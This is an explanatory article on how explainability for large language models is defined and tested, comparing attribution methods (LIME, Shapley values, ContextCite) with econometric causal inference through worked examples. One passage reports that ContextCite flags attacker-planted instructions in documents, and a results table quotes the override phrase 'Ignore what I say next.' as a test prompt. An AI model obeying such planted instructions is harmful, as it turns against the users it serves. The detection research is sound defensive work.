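# How explainability for large language models is defined and evaluated

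## Basic concepts: coefficients, causal effects and language models

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people now use them to grade essays, screen job applications and answer medical questions. Explainability research tries to explain why a model produces a given output, such as a particular score or a refusal. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines explainability as the ability to present a model's behaviour in terms that people can understand. Few researchers would dispute this definition, largely because it doesn't specify what there is to understand.

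Economists have faced a similar problem for much longer. They also try to explain outcomes that have many entangled causes, such as wages, prices and employment, and they have developed fairly strict standards for what one can conclude from a number in a regression. Some researchers now want to apply those standards to language models. Readers need the vocabulary of both fields to judge this proposal.

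### What a language model computes

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a series of layers. In the notation of *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), the input is a⁽⁰⁾ = x, each layer computes a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) from the previous layer's result, and the last result is the output y. The intermediate numbers a⁽ˡ⁾ are the activations, and they differ for every input. The functions f⁽ˡ⁾ depend on the model's parameters, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input.

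Nearly all current models use the Transformer design, whose layers mix information between tokens through self-attention. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes the arithmetic. The layer uses each token's numbers to compute a query, a key and a value, which are also lists of numbers. It multiplies one token's query with the keys of the others, turns the products into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. After the last layer, the model converts the activations into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 runs.

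Anyone can download an open-weight model, inspect every parameter and recompute every activation. The result is a list of billions of multiplications, none of them labelled with a concept such as "politeness" or "France". In a lender's rule that adds 10 points for a degree, the 10 needs no further explanation, because its variable has a name and nothing else in the rule changes its effect. A single parameter in a language model has no named variable, and its effect depends on other parts of the model.

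*Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) adopts the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between two sources of this opacity. Some of it comes from how developers select and process training data, and better records would reduce it. The rest comes from how a network spreads what it has learned over its weights and activations, and Boge considers this part irreducible. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer networks, in effect assume that it can be reduced. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), they have so far produced partial explanations of fairly simple processes.

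Several pathways in a network may each be enough to produce the same behaviour, so incompatible explanations can fit the same run equally well. Better labels would not solve this problem, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats as the central one in the field.

### Five questions that all ask for an explanation

Much of the disagreement over what counts as an explanation comes from people answering different questions.

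- *What simple rule would give nearly the same outputs?* An explanation is a surrogate model, for instance a regression fitted to imitate the language model.
- *What would the output have been if the text had differed in one respect?* An explanation is the causal effect of that feature of the text.
- *What happened inside the network?* An explanation is a mechanism, a set of components and activations that carry out the computation.
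- *What reasons does the model give?* An explanation is the model's own account, in words or numbers.
- *What does this person need to know?* An explanation is whatever helps someone with a task, such as catching the model's mistakes.

All five answers can be correct at once. A regression may predict a model's scores almost perfectly while using none of the steps that the network uses, and a doctor may catch more errors with a crude warning than with a complete description of the network's mechanism. Problems arise when someone treats an answer to one question as an answer to another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also describes a philosophical split between mechanistic interpretability, which embodies a kind of scientific realism in hoping to find the one true algorithm, and pragmatists, who regard explanations as useful models for prediction and control. The definition that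 Herrera adopts is more pragmatic still, because it makes explainability relative to an audience.

Whether a paper uses the word "interpretability" or "explainability" is a poor guide to which of the five questions it answers, because usage varies. Traditionally, according to Atakishiyev and colleagues, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand a model's inner workings without extra processing, as with a small decision tree. Explainability applies when the model is too complex for that and a second method is needed to account for its outputs. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, between internal workings and external insight into behaviour, but Zhao and colleagues use the two words interchangeably. The term "mechanistic interpretability" does not fit the traditional definition, since its practitioners study networks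 that nobody can understand without a great deal of extra processing.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes a more useful distinction, which applies to all five, between an explanation's plausibility and its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, engineers might add to a model a second component that writes explanations, and train that component on explanations written by people. Its explanations will sound right, but nothing in the training requires them to match how the model decides.

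Their main worry is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction. Here a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none. Herrera adds truthfulness, or agreement with the facts, which readers easily confuse with plausibility and faithfulness. Suppose a model rejects an applicant who has no degree, and the stated reason is her lack of a degree. This explanation is truthful and sounds plausible, but it is unfaithful if the score depended on her postcode instead.

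Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that asking people whether an explanation looks good cannot test its faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help people work better without being faithful, and they give a thought experiment. A system marks the words that supposedly mattered to a model's answer, but it marks random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking displays and their performance improves, so the system succeeds as an answer to the fifth question above, even though every display is false about what the model relied on.

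Faithfulness is harder to measure, since nobody has an independent record of the model's "true reasoning" to compare an explanation with. Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the tests in use. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently, which economists will recognise as a regression without interaction terms. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse this third assumption. They expect any method to fail a strict test somewhere, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information, and they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of making a yes-or-no judgement.

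Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers still rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This test is clear, but it differs from deleting the supposedly important words and observing the output, so readers can hardly interpret a faithfulness score without knowing which test produced it.

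### What economists ask of a number

The basic tool is the regression equation. In the notation of Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, a textbook, it reads

Y = β₁D + β₂W + ε,

where Y is the outcome, D the variable of interest, W the other variables (including a constant) and ε the error that remains. Least squares picks the coefficients that make the average squared error as small as possible. The coefficient β₁ then tells by how much the predicted outcome changes when D rises by one unit and W stays the same. If Y is the logarithm of a worker's wage, D marks women and W holds education, experience and occupation, β₁ is the difference in predicted log wages between women and men with the same recorded characteristics.

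Here, "stays the same" refers to an arithmetic adjustment, and nobody has held anything fixed in the world. We can get the same β₁ by removing from both Y and D whatever W predicts linearly, then regressing what remains of Y on what remains of D. According to the textbook, the coefficient therefore describes properties of a prediction rule and generally has nothing to do with causality.

An estimate from a sample also has a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary across new samples of the same size from the same population. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, which covers the population value in about 95% of samples. Chernozhukov and colleagues give an example with 9,212 toy cars on Amazon. They regress the logarithm of a measure of sales on the logarithm of price and obtain a 95% interval for the slope from −0.008 to 0.050.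 More expensive cars therefore sell about as well as cheap ones, or slightly better. The interval is a good one for this association, but not for the effect of raising the price, which is what a seller needs to know. A seller would be wrong to conclude that raising the price would not reduce sales, because a famous brand or a television character raises both the price and the demand.

To state what the seller wanted, most economists use potential outcomes; Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, discusses why economics leans that way rather than towards causal graphs. For each unit, say a worker who might enter a training programme, imagine two outcomes: Y(1), her earnings with the programme, and Y(0), her earnings without it. The individual effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two ever happens, so nobody can observe this difference, and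 statisticians call that the fundamental problem of causal inference. What one can hope to learn is the average treatment effect,

ATE = E(Y(1) − Y(0)),

the mean of the individual effects over a population. The definition presupposes that the treatment is one definite thing and that one worker's treatment leaves the others' outcomes alone. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give obesity as a classic ill-defined treatment, and "a rude tone" may well be another, since there are many ways to be rude.

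The raw difference between trained and untrained workers, E(Y | D = 1) − E(Y | D = 0), generally differs from the average treatment effect. Motivated people are more likely to enrol and would have earned more anyway. This is confounding: something influences both the treatment and the outcome. Random assignment removes it. Without random assignment, Wang and colleagues list the conditions under which data can still deliver the effect. Among people with the same recorded characteristics L, treatment must be as good as random, which means that L contains every confounder. And at every value of L there must be some chance of being treated and some chance of going without. Then

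ATE = E_L( E(Y | D = 1, L) − E(Y | D = 0, L) ).

This means comparing like with like and averaging the comparisons over the whole population. Researchers can check the second condition in the data. The textbook calls the first condition fundamentally untestable, so researchers defend it with knowledge of how people came to be treated.

The estimand is the exact quantity a study aims to estimate, stated before anyone chooses a method. It is identified if an unlimited amount of the available kind of evidence would determine its value. The standard error measures the uncertainty about a quantity that remains because the sample is finite. More data reduces the standard error but does not fix a failure of identification, so identification comes before the standard error.

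Joshi and colleagues apply both terms to language models, using refusals as an example. Suppose that the activations at some layer predict well whether a model will refuse a request. This evidence is enough to answer whether one can predict refusal from the layer, which is one estimand. Whether changing the layer would change the rate of refusal is a different estimand, and it remains unknown because something earlier in the network may cause both the activations and the refusal. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that researchers should state the assumptions behind causal claims, as economists do.

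### A worked example: scoring letters

Suppose a model scores application letters. It gives every letter 50 points, adds 10 if the writer has a degree, and ignores tone. An analyst sees only the letters and their scores, not this rule. There are 100 polite letters, 80 of them from degree holders, and 100 rude ones, 20 of them from degree holders.

| Tone | Degree | Letters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
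| Polite | Yes | 80 | 60 |
| Polite | No | 20 | 50 |
| Rude | Yes | 20 | 60 |
| Rude | No | 80 | 50 |

Tone has no effect on the score, but the polite letters average 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58 points and the rude ones 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 50 = 52. A regression of score on tone alone therefore gives a coefficient of 6. Its standard error, allowing for the spread within each group, is about 0.57, so the 95% interval runs from 4.9 to 7.1 and excludes zero. With a hundred times as many letters in the same proportions, the interval would run from 5.9 to 6.1. More data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the true effect.

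A common textbook check does not catch the mistake either. Students learn that they can trust a coefficient if the error term averages zero at every value of the regressor. Here the errors average exactly zero among both the polite letters and the rude ones. *On the Role of the Zero Conditional Mean Assumption for Causal Inference* (2022) explains that the statistical error is whatever the regression leaves over, so it can average zero even when an omitted variable distorts the coefficient. The zero-mean assumption has to concern the unobserved part of the potential outcomes instead.

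Now the analyst adds the degree to the regression. Polite and rude letters both score 60 among degree holders and 50 among the others, so the regression gives a coefficient of 10 for the degree and 0 for tone. The adjustment formula also gives 0 for tone, since it averages the differences within the two groups, which are both 0. *Long Story Short* (2021) describes omitted variable bias in linear models as the difference between the coefficient in the "short" regression and that in the "long" one, which also includes the missing variables. Here, a degree adds 10 points and is 60 percentage points more common among polite letters, so the bias is 10 × 0.6 = 6 points, which is the whole gap between polite and rude letters.

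The long regression succeeds because the analyst has correctly recorded everything the rule uses, the rule only adds its terms, and all four kinds of letter occur. Small departures from these conditions can make it fail.

If a clerk records the degree incorrectly in one letter out of ten, regardless of tone, the long regression gives, on average, coefficients of about 6.7 for the degree and 2.8 for tone. Tone still has no effect, but its coefficient is positive because tone helps predict the true degree where the record is wrong. Analysts of language models usually have to label such properties from text, often with another model, so errors of this size are a realistic concern.

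If instead every polite letter came from a degree holder and every rude one from someone without a degree, all polite letters would score 60 and all rude ones 50. A rule that gives 10 points for the degree would fit these scores perfectly, but so would one that gives 10 for politeness, or 5 for each. The effect of tone is still 0, but identification fails completely because the analyst cannot learn this from such letters, however many they collect.

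A third case is subtler. Suppose the model gives the extra 10 points only to letters that are polite *and* come from a degree holder. The same regression on the original 200 letters returns 5 for tone and 5 for the degree. As an average effect over these letters, 5 is correct. It describes none of them: politeness is worth 10 points to a degree holder and nothing to anyone else. (The match with the average also depends on the symmetry of this sample. With other proportions the coefficient and the average treatment effect can drift apart.)

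A real language model adds a complication to the economist's example of the worker, because its only evidence of an applicant's education is the letter. If the letter doesn't mention a degree, the model may infer one from polite phrasing. Changing the tone then changes the score, even though the model rewards only education. Whether this counts as an effect of tone depends on the estimand. It should count for an employer who wants to know how much applicants gain by writing politely, but not for someone asking whether the model rewards politeness itself.

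An analyst who can run the model, however, is not limited to existing letters. She can rewrite a rude letter politely, change nothing else and submit both versions. This lets her observe both potential outcomes for the same letter, which a labour economist cannot do for a worker. In the original example, the two scores would be the same, so she would find an effect of zero without running a regression. The difficulty is changing only the politeness, because a polite rewrite also tends to be longer and to sound better educated.

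## Explanation as a simpler model that predicts the language model

On this view, a surrogate model explains a language model if it closely reproduces the language model's outputs over a stated range of inputs. The surrogate is usually a linear regression, because people can read its coefficients. For example, a coefficient might show that adding document 7 to prompts built from a set of 30 documents makes a particular answer 40 percentage points more likely on average.

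The best argument for this view is that anyone can check such an explanation. They use it to predict the output for an input from the stated range that the analyst did not use for fitting, then run the language model and compare. This doesn't require settling what the network's "true reasoning" is, and it works on models whose parameters are secret. Similarly, statisticians have long fitted fast formulas to slow computer simulations. An engineer whose formula predicts a simulation to within 1% for all the designs she is considering can use the formula instead.

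The approach also appeals to economists because an analyst who builds her own prompts can randomly choose which passages to include. Randomization removes the confounding found in the regression of letter scores on tone, so her coefficients estimate the average treatment effect of including each passage.

### From prompts to coefficients

The analyst splits the prompt into n pieces, such as sentences or documents, and lets zᵢ be 1 if piece i is present and 0 if it is missing. She runs the language model on many combinations of pieces and records a number f(z) for each. Usually this is the probability of the answer that the model gave to the full prompt, which saves her from comparing differently worded replies. Then she fits

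f(z) ≈ β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + βₙzₙ

and reads off βᵢ as the attribution of piece i. The coefficient belongs to a piece of text and not to a concept: deleting the sentence that mentions a degree is different from changing the applicant's education, which may show in every other sentence.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits this equation around a single input. It picks the coefficients that minimise

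Σ π(z) [f(z) − β₀ − Σ βᵢzᵢ]² + λ Σ |βᵢ|,

where the first sum runs over the sampled prompts. The weight π(z) is larger for prompts that are closer to the original, so the surrogate is most accurate there. The last term is the LASSO penalty, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero and keeps the explanation short. The analyst chooses both π and λ, and nothing in the method tells her which choice is right.

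Shapley values remove some of this freedom. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised them in the early 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the pieces of the prompt, and f(S) is the output when only the pieces in the set S are present. The share of piece i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

summed over all sets S that leave out i. To see where the factorials come from, imagine adding the pieces to the prompt one at a time in random order. The Shapley value is the average change in output at the moment piece i arrives. According to *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which applies the method to models that read both text and images, it is the only attribution with four properties:

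- the shares add up to the difference between the full prompt and the empty one (efficiency);
- pieces that always make the same difference get the same share (symmetry);
- a piece that never changes anything gets zero (the dummy axiom);
- if one adds two output measures together, the shares add too (linearity).

Computing the formula exactly takes 2ⁿ prompts, which for 30 sentences is more than a billion. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee showed that a regression gives the same numbers. Their method, Kernel SHAP, drops the penalty in its exact form and weights each prompt by

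π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of ways to choose |S| pieces out of n. For the empty and the full prompt this means dividing by zero, and the infinite weight forces the regression to match those two outputs exactly. The analyst can then estimate Shapley values from a sample of prompts. LIME and Shapley values, which look like quite different ideas, turn out to be the same regression with different weights.

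### Two passages that contain the same answer

Suppose a prompt contains a question and two passages, and either passage alone is enough to answer it. The model assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.1 with neither passage and 0.9 with one or both.

Deleting either passage alone from the full prompt doesn't change the output, so a method that deletes pieces one at a time gives both passages a score of zero. The Shapley value averages a passage's contribution over the two orders in which the passages can be added. The first passage added raises the probability by 0.8 and the second adds nothing, so each passage scores 0.4. An ordinary regression on the four possible prompts also gives each passage 0.4, with an intercept of 0.3. It predicts 0.3 with neither passage, 0.7 with one and 1.1 with both, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The regression accounts for 67% of the variation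 in the output (R² = 0.67).

Two other models help clarify what the 0.4 means. In the first, each passage adds 0.4 whether or not the other passage is present, while in the second, the answer requires both passages.

| Rule | Neither | One | Both | Loss from deleting one of two | Shapley value and coefficient | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
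| Each adds its part | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Both needed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 |

The attributions are the same in every row, although deleting one passage leaves the first model's output unchanged and removes nearly all of the last model's. A low R² shows that a sum of separate effects fits poorly, but it does not distinguish redundant passages from passages that only have an effect together. A regression with an interaction term does distinguish them. For example, 0.1 + 0.8z₁ + 0.8z₂ − 0.8z₁z₂ reproduces the first row exactly. But 30 passages form 435 pairs, which is too many coefficients for people to take in at a glance.

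The coefficient also depends on the range of prompts. If the analyst keeps each passage with probability p, independently of the other, the coefficient in the first model is 0.8 × (1 − p), because a passage helps only when the other is missing. This gives 0.4 for p = 0.5 and 0.08 for p = 0.9. LIME's weights have the same effect as raising p, because they favour prompts close to the original, which have few deletions. These numbers are all correct, but they are different estimands, so an attribution is incomplete without its range of prompts, just as a treatment effect is incomplete without its population.

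### ContextCite and its successors

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) apply the procedure to long chatbot prompts, such as a web page followed by a question. They treat each sentence as a piece and keep or drop it with probability one half. They record the probability p of the original answer and convert it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because a regression line can go outside the range from 0 to 1. Then they fit a LASSO that weights all prompts equally.

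Fitting the same regression to log-odds fixes only part of the problem with the duplicate passages. It predicts probabilities of 0.25, 0.75 and 0.96 for neither passage, one passage and both passages, where the true values are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The impossible value of 1.1 is gone, but the regression still assigns a large gain to the second passage.

A statement usually depends on only a few sentences in the context, so the method needs few runs of the model. In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, just two of the context's 98 sentences drive the answer, and their effects roughly add up. Thirty-two random prompts were enough to fit the surrogate. In theory, the number needed grows in proportion to k log d, where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that matter. With as few as 32 prompts, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients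 and similarity of meaning on three datasets of questions and news summaries. It also found more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP did, especially when the number of runs was small.

The method can also help find hidden instructions that an attacker has planted in a document. It gave the planted text the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Meta's Llama-3-8B, and in 85 to 90% of cases in two small sets of attacks on Microsoft's Phi-3-mini.

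A high score means that a sentence made the model more likely to produce a statement, even if the sentence doesn't support that statement. If the model misreads a sentence and answers wrongly, the misread sentence should score high. If the model learned a fact in training, the sentence that states the fact may score close to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also describe an indirect link that the method misses. When a reply says that someone was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the method may find no source for the second statement, because the model can work it out from the first.

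Fitting a separate regression for each answer takes a lot of computation. *Jevidence* (2026), which proposes a rival method that trains one attribution model for all questions, reports that ContextCite needs 129 runs per question when it uses 128 ablations (runs with some pieces removed). *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) also does most of the computation in advance. Its method, AT2, scores a sentence by a weighted sum of the attention it receives from each of the network's attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention. AT2 learns the weight for each head once, from 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 runs. After that, an attribution takes less than half the time of a single run and is about as accurate as one from a separate regression.

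Other researchers skip the regression and try to make it faster to measure the effect of deleting one piece of the prompt at a time. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, reuse calculations shared between prompts, delete whole paragraphs before looking at sentences, and use a small model from the same family in place of the large one. Together these shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times faster. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, also prove an error bound, which they note surrogate models lack for modern AI. Their method estimates the effect of deleting each token to within an error proportional to ε, using a number of model evaluations that grows as √(log(1/ε)) / ε and does not depend on prompt length. They also prove that no method in their setting can do better by more than a constant factor.

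The guarantee requires stability, which means that the complicated joint effects in the model's response must shrink fast enough when tokens are dimmed gradually instead of deleted. Liaw and colleagues found behaviour consistent with this in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Their method still estimates the effect of a single deletion, which is zero for each of the duplicate passages above, so even a perfect estimate would lead the user to conclude that neither passage mattered.

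### A regression on 8,192 prompts

*A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, March 2026) comes closest to what an economist would do. It tested two open-weight models, Mistral-7B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on completing "3+2=". Each prompt could include one of seven instructions and any subset of ten worked examples before the question. Five of the examples were right (such as "1+4=5") and five were wrong (such as "2+2=3"). The study ran all 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 possible prompts.

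The score is the probability that the next token is "5", divided by that probability for the bare question. The bare question therefore scores 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.38 for Mistral and 0.22 for GPT-OSS. The average score over all prompts was 1.05 for Mistral and 2.36 for GPT-OSS. A regression on the 17 components explains 72% of the variation for Mistral and 77% for GPT-OSS (the adjusted R² in the main text is 0.76).

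| Instruction | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| A lone underscore | −0.02 | −0.23 |
| "Pretend you're a math expert." | 0.05 | −3.06 |
| "To do addition, add the two numbers." | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| "To do subtraction, subtract the two numbers." | −0.04 | −0.77 |
| "Ignore what I say next." | 0.07 | −2.93 |
| "To do addition, subtract the two numbers." | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "To do subtraction, add the two numbers." | 0.05 | −0.14 |

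The instructions have counterintuitive effects. Asking GPT-OSS to pretend to be a math expert lowers its score as much as telling it to ignore the question, while the false rule for addition slightly raises both models' scores. The effects of the worked examples are easier to make sense of. All five wrong examples lower both models' scores, with coefficients between −0.09 and −0.75. The right examples all raise GPT-OSS's score and, with one small exception, Mistral's, though mostly by less than the wrong ones lower them.

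The two R² values are similar, but the explained variation comes mostly from different sources in the two models. Because every combination occurs exactly once, one can calculate each source's share from the published coefficients. About five sixths of the explained variation comes from the choice of instruction for GPT-OSS, while about 97% comes from the worked examples for Mistral.

The regressions also predict the score of the bare question poorly. Their intercepts should equal that score, which is 1, but they are 1.60 and 3.32. Lauziere and colleagues treat the intercept as the baseline and express the other effects as percentages of it, which makes those percentages unreliable. The bare question is only one of 8,192 prompts, so it has little influence on a least-squares fit. A regression can therefore describe a range of prompts well on average and still be far off on the one a user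 is most likely to type.

Interactions between worked examples account for some of the misfit. Lauziere and colleagues added terms for combinations of up to four examples, 393 parameters in all, and used LASSO to remove those that contributed little. The adjusted R² rose to 0.85 for Mistral and 0.80 for GPT-OSS. When two wrong examples interacted, the coefficient was usually positive, meaning that the second wrong example does less harm than the first.

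They also computed Shapley values for the 17 components, which correlate with the simple regression coefficients at 0.97 for Mistral and above 0.99 for GPT-OSS. They regard this as validation of the regression, but it is weak validation because in a complete design like this both numbers average the same differences between prompts, with different weights. In the example of the duplicate passages, the Shapley values and coefficients agree perfectly even though the surrogate is wrong about all four prompts.

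### Economists take apart a model's view of inflation

In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) had GPT-3.5-turbo answer the February 2023 round of a Bank of England survey that regularly asks households what they think inflation is. The model answered in the role of about 3,800 respondents, each with the age, income, housing and region of a real one. The prompt also gave recent price rises of 17% for food, 9.8% for restaurants and cafes, 88% for energy and 5% for everything else. The model's training data ended in September 2021, so it did not cover the surge in inflation that followed.

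To measure how much each price mattered, they treated food and restaurants as one item and computed Shapley values for three items, which takes only eight versions of each prompt. The Shapley value for energy prices weights their effect by 1/3 when both other items are at their reference values, by 1/6 in each of the two cases where one of them is raised, and by 1/3 when both are raised.

| Percentage points of perceived inflation | Food and restaurants | Energy | Everything else |
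|---|---|---|---|
| Raising one item alone | 7.04 | 1.74 | 2.10 |
| Shapley value | 6.18 | 2.79 | 1.76 |

Energy counts for 60% more in the Shapley decomposition, evidently because news of high energy prices raises the model's answer more when food prices are also high. A test that changes one price at a time misses this interaction. If the three items were weighted by their shares in the official price index, they would contribute about 2.4, 3.6 and 3.9 points. The model therefore gives far too much weight to food, as other research finds households do, and too little to everything else.

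For the human respondents, Anesti and colleagues could only regress the average survey answer on the prices at the time. The coefficient for food was about 0.3 whichever years they used, but the coefficient for "everything else" ranged from 0.11 to 0.67, and the one for energy changed sign. They avoided this instability with the language model because they could set each price themselves.

Still, the decomposition depends on its reference point, here zero inflation in every item, and it reduces a whole curve to one number. When the researchers varied food inflation over a wide range, the model's answer rose steadily at first but stopped rising before food inflation reached its early 2023 level, which a share of 6.18 points doesn't show.

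### Testing a surrogate

Under this definition, an explanation can be tested by checking whether the surrogate predicts the model's outputs on held-out prompts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the linear datamodeling score. For each held-out prompt, they add up the attributions of the sentences it contains, then compute the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities. They advise users to compute this score before trusting an attribution. However, rank correlation compares only the order of the values, so a surrogate can score well even when its predicted probabilities are inaccurate. With the duplicate passages, the score over the four prompts is 0.82, although each prediction is off by 0.2.

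Deletion tests use only the highest-scoring pieces. The top-k drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability after removing the k highest-scoring pieces, and a larger fall means a better attribution. Two related measures suit explanations that simply mark part of a text as important. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability after deleting the marked part, and should be large. Sufficiency is the fall after keeping only the marked part, and should be close to zero.

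In the example, marking one passage gives a sufficiency of 0, which is perfect, but a comprehensiveness of 0, which is the worst result. Marking both passages gives a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.8, which are both ideal. The choice of k also matters, because no method can do well on a top-1 test here, whatever scores it assigns.

These tests all define importance by the effect of deleting text, and most of the methods fit their scores to data from such deletions. A good result shows that the surrogate predicts the effect of deletions, but it would take a separate test to show whether it also predicts the effect of a paraphrase or a contradicting passage.

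### Unnatural inputs

Deleting text can produce prompts that nobody would write, and we may learn little about a model's behaviour on normal prompts from its behaviour on nonsense. Even when the remaining text reads well, its meaning may have changed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the sentence about Charlie, "He" refers to John. The score for that sentence then reflects both the loss of one fact and the appearance of a false one. Words depend on each other even more than sentences do, which may be why ContextCite's scores for words predicted held-out prompts less well than its scores for sentences.

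One reply is to leave the text in place and stop the network from attending to it. AT2 does this, and so does *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces the sources of an AI agent's statements through long conversations and runs ContextCite this way. The remaining words keep their positions, and separate sentences don't become adjacent. But a prompt with hidden parts is hardly more natural than one with missing parts, since no user could submit it. Liaw and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how to reduce a token's influence, and that whether their guarantee holds depends on the method chosen.

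A better reply to the objection, where possible, is to choose pieces that are present in some real prompts and absent from others. For example, a search system may or may not retrieve a given document, and a company may or may not put a given instruction at the top of every prompt. Each of the 8,192 prompts in Lauziere and colleagues' study is something a user could type. The objection has little force for prompts like these, but it gets stronger as the pieces get smaller.

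### Impossibility results

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that Shapley values can be no better than guessing for some of the questions that people use them to answer. The problem arises even in a model with a single input. Suppose a lender's model uses only income and gives an applicant who earns £40,000 a 70% chance of approval, while the average over all applicants is 50%. Shapley values must add up to the difference, so income gets +0.2. This value doesn't show whether a higher income would help her, because it would be the same whether the chance of approval was still rising at £40,000 or had peaked at £35,000 and was falling.

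The theorem covers every method that is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline, and linear, meaning that in a model without interactions each input gets the score it would have alone. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, a popular gradient method, have both properties. Suppose a user wants to tell from the attribution which of two behaviours a model has near some input, for instance whether its output rises or falls. For any attribution and any local behaviour, some moderately flexible model has both. So no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee a better combination of true and false alarm rates than random guessing.

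This is a worst case, and both methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, and both methods performed close to chance at identifying which way to change an input to raise the output and whether the output is sensitive to an input at all. On simple tabular data, LIME and plain gradients could do better.

The proof assumes inputs that vary continuously, and Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to inputs with more than a few distinct values. A passage that is either present or absent has only two, so the theorem doesn't seem to cover most regressions on prompts. The table of three rules shows that these regressions still have the underlying problem, since the same 0.4 is compatible with a loss of 0, 0.4 or 0.8. Other theorems limit what any regression summary can convey, however one fits it. Bilodeau and colleagues propose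 deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly about that. Someone who wants to know whether an answer would stay the same without a certain passage should delete the passage and run the model again. A surrogate is worth fitting when the question concerns many combinations at once, such as which five of a hundred sentences to keep, and one can then use held-out prompts to test whether it is good enough.

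Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a different limit in *The Attribution Impossibility*, and a computer has checked their proof. When input variables are correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be at once faithful to the model, stable when engineers retrain the model from a different random start, and complete, meaning it ranks every pair. In 68% of 77 public datasets, retraining changed the order of some variables. They recommend averaging over many retrained models and reporting ties.

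This limit matters less for a regression on prompts, because the regression explains one fixed model and the analyst varies each part of the prompt independently. It matters again for claims about what language models in general respond to. For example, an instruction to pretend to be a math expert helps only one of Mistral and GPT-OSS, although these are two different models, not two training runs of the same one.

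## Explanation as the causal effect of a feature of the text

Many researchers think an explanation of a model's output should show how the output would change if one concept in the text were different. For example, an employer who uses a model to score application letters may want to know whether the scores depend on gender. To find out, the employer needs to know what score a female applicant would have received as a man. Deleting one sentence from her letter won't show this, because her gender may also be evident from her first name, a pronoun or the sports she mentions.

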